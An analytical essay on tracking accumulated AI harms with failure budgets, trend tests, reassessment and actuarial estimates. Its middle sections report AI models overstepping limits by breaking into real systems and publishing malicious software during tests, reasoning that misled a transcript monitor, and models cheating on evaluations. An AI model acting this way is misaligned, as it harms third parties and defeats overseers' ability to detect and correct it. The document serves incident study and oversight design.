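The rule has the same weakness as the cumulative sum, because a manufacturer that foresaw one error in 1,000 would have no increase to report. It also works only if somebody records the minor incidents. Still, it shows that a legislature can require companies to report a trend without requiring a full report on each event. Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data after release, but as Mengesha and colleagues point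 out, it does not specify how to analyse them, a gap that trend tests could fill.

### Four stocks that developers could measure

A stock of harm is useful to a budget only if people can count and reduce it. At least four AI harms nearly meet these conditions.

| Stock | Unit | Data source | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched flaws in AI-written code | One exploitable flaw in one program in use | Repeated security scans, and records of which code an AI wrote | Patching every affected copy |
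| Accounts and files left behind by agents | One working account, password or file that nobody is responsible for | Login systems, agents' transcripts, searches of public sites | Closing the account, cancelling the password, deleting the file |
| Synthetic text in training data | Share of words that a model wrote | Records of origin, or samples checked with a detector | Filtering, and keeping or adding human text |
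| Lost human skill | Shortfall in performance without AI, compared with an earlier baseline | Professional registries and regular tests without AI | Practice without AI |

Most data on flaws in code measure the flow of new flaws, not the accumulated stock. For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning software, gave more than 100 language models 80 programming tasks in which a programmer could easily introduce a known type of security flaw. The models introduced such a flaw 45% of the time. Because Veracode chose tasks prone to these flaws, the 45% rate can't be applied to all AI-written code. The test also could not measure how many flaws reach working programs or how long they stay there.

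Repair times help to estimate how many flaws are outstanding. Veracode's *State of Software Security 2025* reports that organisations take an average of 252 days to fix a flaw. When the number of outstanding flaws is steady, it equals the number added each month multiplied by the average number of months taken to fix one. A company that adds ten flaws a month and takes 252 days (8.4 months) to fix each will therefore have about 84 outstanding. This is an underestimate if the company never fixes some flaws. Veracode's average covers code written by both people and AI. To measure the AI share, developers would have to label the code that agents write and keep the label when others edit it.

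Nobody publishes a regular count of what agents leave behind, but the German wiki, where agents posted under more than 3,700 names, gives an idea of how quickly leftover accounts and files can accumulate. The closest available figures are for passwords and access keys that programmers have accidentally published in their code. GitGuardian, which sells software to detect them, found in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* that 70% of the working credentials it had detected in public code in 2022 were still valid.

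If owners cancelled these at a steady rate over the two to three years in between, they were removing only 1% to 1.5% of the stock each month. At that rate, if new leaks kept arriving steadily, the stock would level off at between five and a half and eight and a half years' worth of new leaks. People leaked most of these credentials, so the figure doesn't measure what agents do. But agents create accounts and keys faster than people can, and the owner may not know they exist. An agent's developer could keep the stock small by recording each account when the agent opens it and closing it when the task ends.

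A related stock may build up inside the assistants. Li and colleagues observe that when an assistant remembers earlier sessions, a mistaken assumption can persist just as a useful preference can. With users' permission, one could count the false entries in a sample of their stored memories, and the repair is simply to delete them.

Lost skill is different because the stock is something valuable, the skill itself, and the harm is how much it has shrunk. The endoscopy studies show how to measure this loss and how uncertain the results can be. Airlines had a comparable problem long before modern AI. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration asked them to have pilots fly by hand more often, after finding an increase in manual handling errors. A hospital could track the fall in its unassisted detection rate in percentage points and schedule practice when the fall passes a set level. Outside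 medicine, very few employers have the earlier baseline they would need to measure such a fall.

### Synthetic text and model collapse

Among the stocks that AI adds to over time, synthetic text has the most developed theory. Companies train language models largely on text from the web, which now contains a great deal written by earlier models. The theory concerns model collapse, a loss of quality and variety over successive generations of models, each trained on the output of the last.

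Rare material disappears first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 concerns an obscure subject, and a model that has learned this proportion perfectly generates the 1,000 sentences used to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the subject, in which case neither the successor nor any later generation can learn about it.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a small language model on a collection of Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new collection of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. The models got steadily worse at predicting the original articles, and later ones produced more sentences that the original model would never have written. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round,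 the decline was slight.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't discard all existing web data each time they train a new model. They compared replacing the old data in every generation with adding new synthetic data to it. In a simple, exactly solvable statistical model, replacement made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, the error never exceeded about 1.64 (π²/6) times its first-generation value. By generation n, the newest synthetic data make up only 1/n of the total, and their contribution to the error is proportional to the square of that share, so the total error follows the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which converges to π²/6. Experiments with language models and image generators agreed with the theory.

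This result leaves the question open. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) analysed models trained on a fixed mixture of real and synthetic data and found that even a small synthetic share can cap performance, so that adding more data of the same mixture stops helping. The two papers make different assumptions about what happens to the real data and how good the synthetic data are. Companies also deliberately train on synthetic text they have checked, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems, and often get better models.

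Most measurements of AI-written text on the web cover new pages. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran an AI-text detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It reported in 2025 that AI had written about half of new articles by late 2024, and that the share had then levelled off. But a training collection also includes older text. If an archive holds ten years' worth of human writing and half of each new year's output is synthetic, only 14% of the archive is synthetic after four years. Detectors also make mistakes and are likely to miss AI text that a person has edited.

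A failure budget could record the synthetic share of a training collection, but counting it against the budget would be premature. The experiments suggest that whether developers preserve enough human text matters more than the synthetic share. A company could set a minimum amount of human text instead of a maximum amount of synthetic text.

### Which small harms should nobody add up?

Radiation protection gives a good reason for counting slow harm, but its experts also warn against doing so carelessly. The collective dose is the sum of individual doses across a population. It is 10 sieverts whether 10,000 people each receive 1 millisievert or 100 people each receive 100 millisieverts. The ICRP estimated the risk of harm from low doses, mainly fatal cancer, at about 5% per sievert.

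The ICRP says that nobody should calculate deaths from trivial doses by multiplying the collective dose by a risk estimate. For example, if a billion people each receive a thousandth of a millisievert, the collective dose is 1,000 sieverts, and a risk of 5% per sievert gives 50 cases of serious harm. Harrison and colleagues repeat the warning for very large populations, and call such results "more misleading than informative". The 5% comes from much higher doses, and the calculation assumes that risk remains proportional to dose even at very low doses. Across a billion people, a small error in that assumption can add many cases that would never occur.

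Harm B does not have this problem. Each customer loses $20, and anyone can check a sample of the losses, so the total can be calculated without extrapolating from large harms to small ones. The warning does apply to an estimate that starts with the effect of heavy chatbot use on a few vulnerable people, assumes that light use has a proportionally smaller effect, and multiplies the result by a billion users. A company can reasonably add up small losses it has observed, but it should not convert a speculative risk per conversation into a number of injured people.

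The ICRP still recommends the collective dose for comparing ways of protecting people, for example when an employer must choose between a relatively large dose for a few workers and a smaller one for many. Uncertainty about the risk per sievert matters less in such comparisons because it affects both options. Likewise, a company could use an uncertain estimate of harm per conversation to decide which of two versions of a chatbot to release, without counting that estimate against its failure budget.

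### The missing denominator

The hypothetical company can calculate harm B because it knows the error rate in a sample and that it completes 10 million tasks each month. Outsiders rarely know the number of tasks. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reported harms double in a year, an incident count can't show whether AI systems are failing more often, people are using them twice as much, or victims and journalists are reporting more of what happens.

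Santoro's exception is autonomous vehicles, for which regulators can obtain both the number of crashes and the number of miles driven. In medicine, it is not even clear what to divide the harm by. The denominator could be the number of AI outputs, the number of decisions in which a clinician responded to an output, or the number of patient visits during which a system was running. Suppose a hospital links 60 injuries to AI in a year with a million outputs, 20,000 decisions and 5,000 visits. It could correctly report a rate of 0.006% per output, 0.3% per decision or 1.2% per visit.

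Without good data on either harm or use, estimates of harm can swing widely from year to year. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. For 2024 they found two matching incidents, with two cases of harm. For 2025 they found 12, with an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Three of the 12 entries were composite accounts that drew on wider warnings or statistics, and they probably supply most of the total. The increase therefore doesn't show that chatbots became thousands of times more dangerous in a year.

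A stock of harm does not always need to be divided by the volume of use. If customers are still owed $542,000, the debt is the same whether the service completed a million tasks or a billion. The company does need the volume of use to estimate the total from a sample, and to find out whether the stock is growing because the model has become worse or because more people use it. Managers would repair the model in the first case. In the second, they would hire more people to handle refunds or slow the growth in use.

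Measuring a stock also requires more accurate data than measuring a trend. Mengesha and colleagues focus on trends because a bias that stays the same from year to year largely cancels out. That bias remains when measuring a stock. A scanner that always finds half of the flaws will correctly show that their number has doubled, but its count will still be half the true total, so a company could appear to be below its limit when it has exceeded it.

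Their method sensibly gives no figure when the data are so poor that experts' plausible estimates differ by more than a factor of 100. A company could adopt the same rule and enter "unknown" in its accounts. That is better than entering zero, provided that somebody has to explain at each review what it would take to produce a number.

### Where to set the limit

The limit of 500 points for harm B is arbitrary. A limit on a stock would ideally mark the level beyond which the harm becomes much worse or impossible to repair, but nobody knows where those levels are for AI.

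Even climate scientists, who have studied the carbon budget for decades, keep revising their estimates of it. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) estimates that the world can emit 130 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C, or 30 billion for an 83% chance. The central estimate did not change from the year before, although people had emitted about 42 billion tonnes in the meantime, because scientists also found that human-caused warming had risen less than they expected. The budget depends even more on the temperature limit. At the start of 2026, the Global Carbon Project put it at 170 billion tonnes for 1.5°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C.

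An AI company could avoid the question, at least at first, by basing the limit on how much harm it can repair. At the ten minutes per refund assumed earlier, five reviewers can clear about 15,400 errors in 90 days, or 309 points. With a limit of 309 points, the company could always compensate everyone within one 90-day period once the errors stopped. Harm B would reach that limit in the second month.

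A limit of this kind is flawed because a company could raise it by hiring more reviewers, without improving the model. It also doesn't address whether customers should have to tolerate the errors at all. But managers can calculate it now, and breaching it has a clear meaning. No one could claim the same of a critical level of synthetic text.

### Separate accounts for separate harms

A refund, an unpatched flaw, an abandoned account and a missed growth in the colon have no common unit. The hypothetical budget converts them all to dollars, which is reasonable for refunds and tolerable for flaws. Converting a hospital's loss of skill to dollars would mean putting a price on each missed diagnosis.

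Radiation protection comes closest to having a common unit of harm, but even that unit doesn't cover every kind. The effective dose combines the radiation that different organs receive, weighting each organ by its contribution to the overall risk of cancer and inherited disease. This works because the weights refer to similar kinds of harm. The ICRP still sets separate limits for the skin, the hands and feet, and the lens of the eye, where enough radiation damages tissue directly. A worker with a low effective dose can still exceed the limit for the eyes.

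A company that tracked its stocks of harm could likewise add up financial losses in one total and keep separate limits for unpatched flaws, abandoned accounts and lost skill, so that a good result in one could not hide a bad result in another. It would also need to look at who bears the harm. Li and colleagues warn that an average can conceal a group of users who are doing badly, though they add that searching through many groups can produce false findings. In harm B, a stock of 542 points could mean that 27,100 customers have each lost $20, or that a few hundred small businesses that use the service every day have each lost more than $1,000.

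## Reassessing past incidents on a schedule

A limit on accumulated harm is only as good as the figures in the account, and some of those figures will turn out to be wrong. The hypothetical company closed its first period at 61 points, and none of its rules would lead anyone to look at that total again. Reassessment means scoring a past period again with what people have learned since. It involves three separate tasks:

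- searching old records for failures that nobody recognised at the time;
- rescoring known failures whose damage or cause now looks different;
- estimating how many failures are still undiscovered.

The company needs to search for the errors behind Harm B because it never logged them. Harm C is already in the log and needs a new score. The company can include failures that nobody has found in its accounts only as an estimate.

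### Anthropic's search of old transcripts

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of its model Claude's reasoning and actions in 141,006 cybersecurity test runs where Claude could have reached the internet. The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed that month came from six of these runs, four of which were against the same organisation.

Anthropic used AI agents for the July search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It scanned the missing set and found the January incident, in a run that the July search had apparently never examined.

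The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

If a close reading costs 100 times as much as the first check, searching in two stages costs about 3% of what reading everything closely would. But the first stage discards any transcript that doesn't match its filter. A filter for internet access could easily miss harm C, because an agent can write a flaw into shared code without going online. The company would need a different filter for each kind of failure.

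The search found all four known incidents again, which is a rough test of how well it works. A search that detected only half of such incidents would have a one-in-16 chance of finding all four, so the true detection rate is probably higher. The result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar failures, because the same partner built the tests that produced all four incidents, and the searchers already knew about those incidents.

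The result also depends on where the company set the severity threshold. It ruled out only incidents as serious as the first four, so the milder cases the company disclosed in October, such as the visa forms and the false police tip, don't contradict it. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

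Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Sampling works well for measuring common failures but often misses rare ones. A random 1% sample of July's 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six that mattered, and a 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance.

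A model that reads transcripts can also be misled by them. Anthropic tried one of its routine monitors on the run in which its model Mythos 5 published malicious software. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was a simulation. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anyone searching old records should therefore check what an agent did separately from how the agent explained it.

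### A diagnosis that changed in six weeks

On 30 July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The test instructions had wrongly said there was no internet access, so the models had "arguably reasonably" assumed that real systems were part of the exercise. By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming its operational security and two problems in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

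The full assessment followed on 9 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. In it, Anthropic classed both problems as misalignment. The company also said it should not have based such strong claims about what Claude believed solely on what Claude had said.

Researchers got much of the new evidence by restarting the models partway through the transcripts, sometimes after editing the information the models could see. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stood down. The July report had also credited an internal research model with stopping once it realised that its target was real. In most of the reruns that model carried on attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

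Reassessment can also make an incident look milder. On 10 September the company corrected two details in the new report. The research model had gained access to one neighbouring system, not several, and the malicious software had been online for less than an hour instead of about 90 minutes.

In the hypothetical budget, the new diagnosis would not change the scores, because the damage was the same, but it would matter for the next release. If a faulty network setting was the only cause, engineers can correct it and proceed. But if the model's training contributed, the same model may also behave recklessly in other environments. A reassessment should therefore update an incident's recorded cause as well as its points.

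The revised diagnosis still comes from the company, and its researchers did not find a single root cause. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

### OpenAI's framework for new reports

OpenAI's September 2026 framework is mainly about getting the first report out. Any employee can flag a possible case of misalignment, and the company's safety and alignment teams then investigate and decide whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks.

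| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, and may require notifying third parties | No fixed timetable |

The breach of Hugging Face would have gone on the slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The cases that matter most to outsiders may therefore have no deadline.

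ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* explains that each report will cover what happened, any harm, how the company discovered the behaviour and what it will do next. OpenAI intends to publish even when it has not fully explained or mitigated the behaviour, according to a statement in EdexLive's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. That is a good way to inform people quickly, but it makes reassessment more important because a first diagnosis can be incomplete, as Anthropic's was in July.

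Neither Gulf News nor ITPro mentions a step for reopening a published case or a date for checking it again. OpenAI calls the framework a work in progress, but that refers to the rules, not the individual cases. The process also starts when an employee flags something, so it does not replace a regular search. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages.

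Each report could include a review date, perhaps six months later, when someone who did not write the report would reassess the harm, the cause and the repair.

### Restating a closed budget

Restating a closed budget means replacing the total for a finished period with a corrected one. The international accounting standard IAS 8 sets out when companies must do this with their financial accounts. A company that overlooked reliable information it could reasonably have obtained at the time has made an error and must correct the old period's figures. If it made a reasonable estimate that later events changed, it records the difference in the current period and leaves the old accounts as they were.

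Under that rule, the undercount of harm B is an error because the company had the outputs and could have checked them. It would therefore restate its first period from 61 points to 661. Revising the count for harm C is closer to a change in an estimate, because even a reviewer who knew about the flaw on the first day could have justified only 21 points. The rest would count in the period of the attack.

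The accounting rule works less well for harm C because overspending a failure budget halts releases. Charging the attack to the current period could block releases from a team whose current agent no longer writes such flaws. With the two accounts described earlier, the company would restate the first period in its open account and charge the operational budget only if the cause of the harm remained.

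If a revised total shows that the company exceeded its budget in an earlier period, it is too late to halt the releases that followed, so the breach needs some other consequence. The company could reduce the next year's allowance or require managers to explain why the original total was so low. It should also keep the original total beside the revised one, as statistical offices do with economic growth figures, so that readers can judge from the gap how far to trust the latest total.

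### What a review recovers from harms B and C

The restated total for the first period depends on when the review takes place and whether the company kept its service's old outputs.

| Time of review | Outputs kept | Outputs deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Close of the period, day 90 | 61 | 61 |
| First reassessment, day 180 | 661 | 61 |
| First reassessment after the attack | 2,661 | 2,061 |

The review counts harm C in full against the failure budget, but only after the customers have lost their money. It could prevent the loss only if it also covered the code, for example with a newer security scanner that found the flaw before day 540.

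Harm B enters the total only if the company kept data on events that it had chosen not to log. A random sample is enough. Keeping 1% of the period's 30 million tasks would give 300,000 tasks, with about 300 errors among them. An automated check could flag likely errors for a person to confirm. If the check caught nearly all the errors, the estimate for the whole period would be about 600 points, give or take 11%.

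The same sample would have only a 1% chance of including the task that produced harm C, so the company needs two rules for keeping records. It can keep a small sample of ordinary output and a complete record of the few actions that could do great damage later, such as changes to shared code.

This would also limit the harm to privacy. European data protection law forbids companies from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than their purpose requires. The material Anthropic lists in its largest search came mostly from testing and training, where this problem is smaller. A company that searched 481 million customer conversations would need a much stronger justification.

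The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. A review on day 180 could therefore still find harm B, but nobody could trace harm C back to the agent after the attack unless the company had kept the relevant logs for longer.

### Estimating failures that nobody has found

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists estimating risks for insurance policies as one use of incident data. People who run failure budgets could in turn learn from insurers, who have to set money aside for accidents that have already happened but that nobody has yet claimed for. Insurers call these claims "incurred but not reported".

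The chain-ladder method is the usual way to estimate failures that have happened but have not yet been reported. It measures how much the counts for earlier periods grew as reports came in. Suppose the hypothetical company tracks its known failures by the quarter in which they happened. The figures in brackets are projections.

| Quarter of failure | Known by the end of that quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later |
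|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| Second | 15 | 24 | (30) |
| Third | 12 | (19) | (24) |

In both older quarters, the count grew by a factor of 1.6 in the first three months after the quarter ended. In the first quarter it then grew by another 1.25, from 16 to 20. The 12 failures known in the newest quarter therefore imply about

12 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 24.

The known totals of 20, 24 and 12 suggest that failures halved in the latest quarter, but the projected totals of 20, 30 and 24 show a fall of only a fifth. The method also deals with growing use, because it compares each quarter only with its own earlier count.

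The method assumes, however, that people will discover new failures at the same pace as old ones. AI companies keep changing their models and their detection tools. If a new tool finds within the quarter all the failures that used to take nine months to find, the 12 known failures are the full total, but the method still predicts 24. A new agent that works on longer tasks might make the method predict too few failures, because the agent's mistakes could stay hidden for longer.

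One-off searches can also distort growth factors. Anthropic's July review found three incidents in a day, which would appear in a table like this as sudden growth in the older quarters. If the company never searched so thoroughly again, growth factors based on that year would be too high.

Doubling also works poorly when counts are small. If the newest quarter has no known failures, the estimate is zero. Actuaries often use the Bornhuetter–Ferguson method in such cases. They start with an independent estimate of the quarter's total, say 20 failures based on the number of tasks. Since counts normally double, they assume that half of the 20 are still unreported and add those ten to the known failures. The estimate is then ten if no failures are known and 22 if 12 are known.

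Neither calculation accounts for harms that take longer to surface than the period the table covers. Harm C's damage comes 18 months after the flaw, so growth factors that stop after nine months would miss it. Insurers had this problem with asbestos, which can cause disease decades after exposure and led to claims under policies they had sold long before.

Two independent searches can provide an estimate of how many failures were missed, without any history. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 failures in a set of transcripts and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the failures the first one found, so those 15 are probably about half of a total of 30. Together the reviewers found 25, leaving about five unfound. If both reviewers overlook the same kinds of failure, as two copies of one model might, the estimate will be too low.

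Without a second search, a company can only report a minimum number of incidents. METR reported a minimum for its own evaluations. A quick review found more than 100 model solutions that METR judged to be cheating, and METR said there were probably more.

### Cumulative reports on medicines

Drug makers combine quick reports on single events with a slower review of everything they know. In the EU, they must report a serious suspected side effect within 15 days. They must also file periodic reports on the drug's benefits and risks. These follow the format for "periodic benefit-risk evaluation reports" in guideline E2C(R2) from the International Council for Harmonisation, a body of drug regulators and industry groups.

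Each report covers the latest interval and all the data to date. The manufacturer estimates how many patients have taken the drug, lists possible new risks it is investigating or has finished investigating, and weighs the known risks against the benefits. Under the standard EU schedule, a report is due every six months for the first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. Regulators can set a different schedule for a particular drug.

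Cumulative data can reveal a pattern that no single interval would. Suppose 100,000 patients take a drug in each half-year, and on average one of them would develop a certain liver disease anyway. Three cases in the first half-year are not very alarming, since chance alone would produce three or more about 8% of the time. If three cases occur in each of the first four half-years, the total is 12 instead of the expected four. Chance alone would produce 12 or more cases less than 0.1% of the time.

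A similar report for an AI service would have several advantages over a budget that restarts at zero. A suspected harm would stay on the list until somebody gave a reason for closing it. The company would have to state how much people used the service, which outsiders rarely know. It would also have to consider benefits, so it could argue that they justified harm B's average cost of two cents a task.

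The main difficulty is that a drug remains the same substance for decades, whereas a company may replace its AI model several times a year. Few models would stay in use long enough to accumulate much data in files of their own, but if one file covered them all, failures of a retired model could obscure an improvement in the current one. A company could keep a single file for the service and break down the results by model. It might also never move to reporting only every three years, since each major change would be a reason to return to the six-month schedule.

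### How often to look

Safety engineers face a similar choice with equipment that sits idle until an emergency, such as a shutdown valve in a chemical plant. If the valve jams, nobody notices until the next test or the next emergency. Let λ be the number of such faults per year and T the time between tests in years. On average, the chance that the valve is in a failed state at any given moment is about

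λ × T/2.

The formula includes a factor of one half because a fault is equally likely to begin at any time between two tests, so on average it goes undetected for half the interval. With one fault every five years and a test every three months, the chance that a fault is present at any given moment is 0.2 × 0.25/2, or 2.5%. With a test once a year, it is 10%. The formula is accurate only if faults are rare compared with tests, every test finds any fault present, and engineers repair it at once.

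A company can use the same reasoning to balance the cost of reviews against the damage that hidden faults do between them. If a review costs c and a hidden fault does damage d per year, the yearly cost is

c/T + λ × d × T/2.

This total is lowest when its two terms are equal, which gives T = √(2c/(λd)). Suppose a fault like harm B arises once a year and costs $6,667 a day, and a $5,000 review would find it. The best interval is then about 23 days, and reviews and damage together cost about $156,000 a year. With a review every 90 days, they would cost about $320,000 a year.

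These figures depend on a guess about the fault rate, but the square root makes the answer less sensitive to errors in that guess. If faults were four times as common as the company thought, the best interval would be half as long.

The assumption that every test finds every fault is harder to defend. Suppose the valve test finds only 80% of faults, and the other 20% last until a complete overhaul every three years. With quarterly tests, the average chance that the valve is in a failed state rises from 2.5% to 8%, and monthly tests would reduce it only to 6.7%. Most of the remaining risk comes from faults the test misses, so a better test would help far more than a more frequent one. Anthropic's first search had a similar weakness. Repeating it every week would not have revealed the January incident if the agents had skipped the same transcripts each time.

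Harm C allows time for five quarterly reviews before the attack. If each had an independent 30% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of at least one finding it would be 83%. If all five used the same scanner, and it could not recognise this type of flaw, the chance would be zero. A company should therefore vary its methods between reviews. It should also search again whenever a better tool becomes available or another company discloses a new kind of failure, as Anthropic did in July, rather than wait for the next scheduled review.

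### Judging the past with hindsight

People who know how an event turned out tend to think the outcome was obvious. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving people accounts of unfamiliar historical events. Those he told about a particular outcome rated it more likely than those he did not tell, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew.

Hindsight can bias a reviewer who reassesses harm C after the attack. The reviewer may conclude that any competent engineer would have predicted the attack, but if attackers exploit only one such flaw in 100, giving it a low priority may have been reasonable. The company can reduce this bias by having someone rate a batch of old flaws without knowing which ones attackers exploited.

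The company can also record both the damage that occurred, 2,001 points, and the expected damage, 21 points. The actual damage belongs in the account of harm whether or not anyone could have foreseen it, but the expected damage is a fairer basis for judging the team. If the company had already charged the 21 points, it should replace them with the 2,001 after the attack instead of adding the two together. It should likewise reduce the charge for a flaw once engineers have patched it. Otherwise, reassessment would only raise the totals, which would eventually overstate the harm.

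### The incentive not to look

A company that never looks for old failures keeps more of its budget, and may also avoid lawsuits and bad publicity.

Counting an estimate of undiscovered failures in advance would weaken this incentive. In the insurance example, the company would count 24 failures against the newest quarter from the start, 12 known and 12 estimated. Each new failure it found would replace an estimated one, so the total would rise only if it found more than 12 new ones. If a thorough search found only five, the total would fall to 17, and the company would benefit from searching.

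The estimate depends on how much earlier counts grew. A company that has never searched its records will have seen little growth, so it will predict few undiscovered failures even if there are many. A regulator could prevent this by using growth factors from companies that do search, at least until the company has a reliable record of its own, but those factors might not suit a different kind of service.

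US pilots who accidentally break a rule can usually avoid a penalty if they report it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA, unless they committed a crime or caused an accident. A company could similarly count failures that it finds and discloses itself less heavily against its operational budget, while still recording all of the damage in the open account. The reduction would have to be modest, or companies might worry too little about preventing failures.

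Outside reviewers are a useful addition because the problems they find don't count against them. Anthropic's agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. The planned review was useful even before the investigation began, because Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing material for METR.
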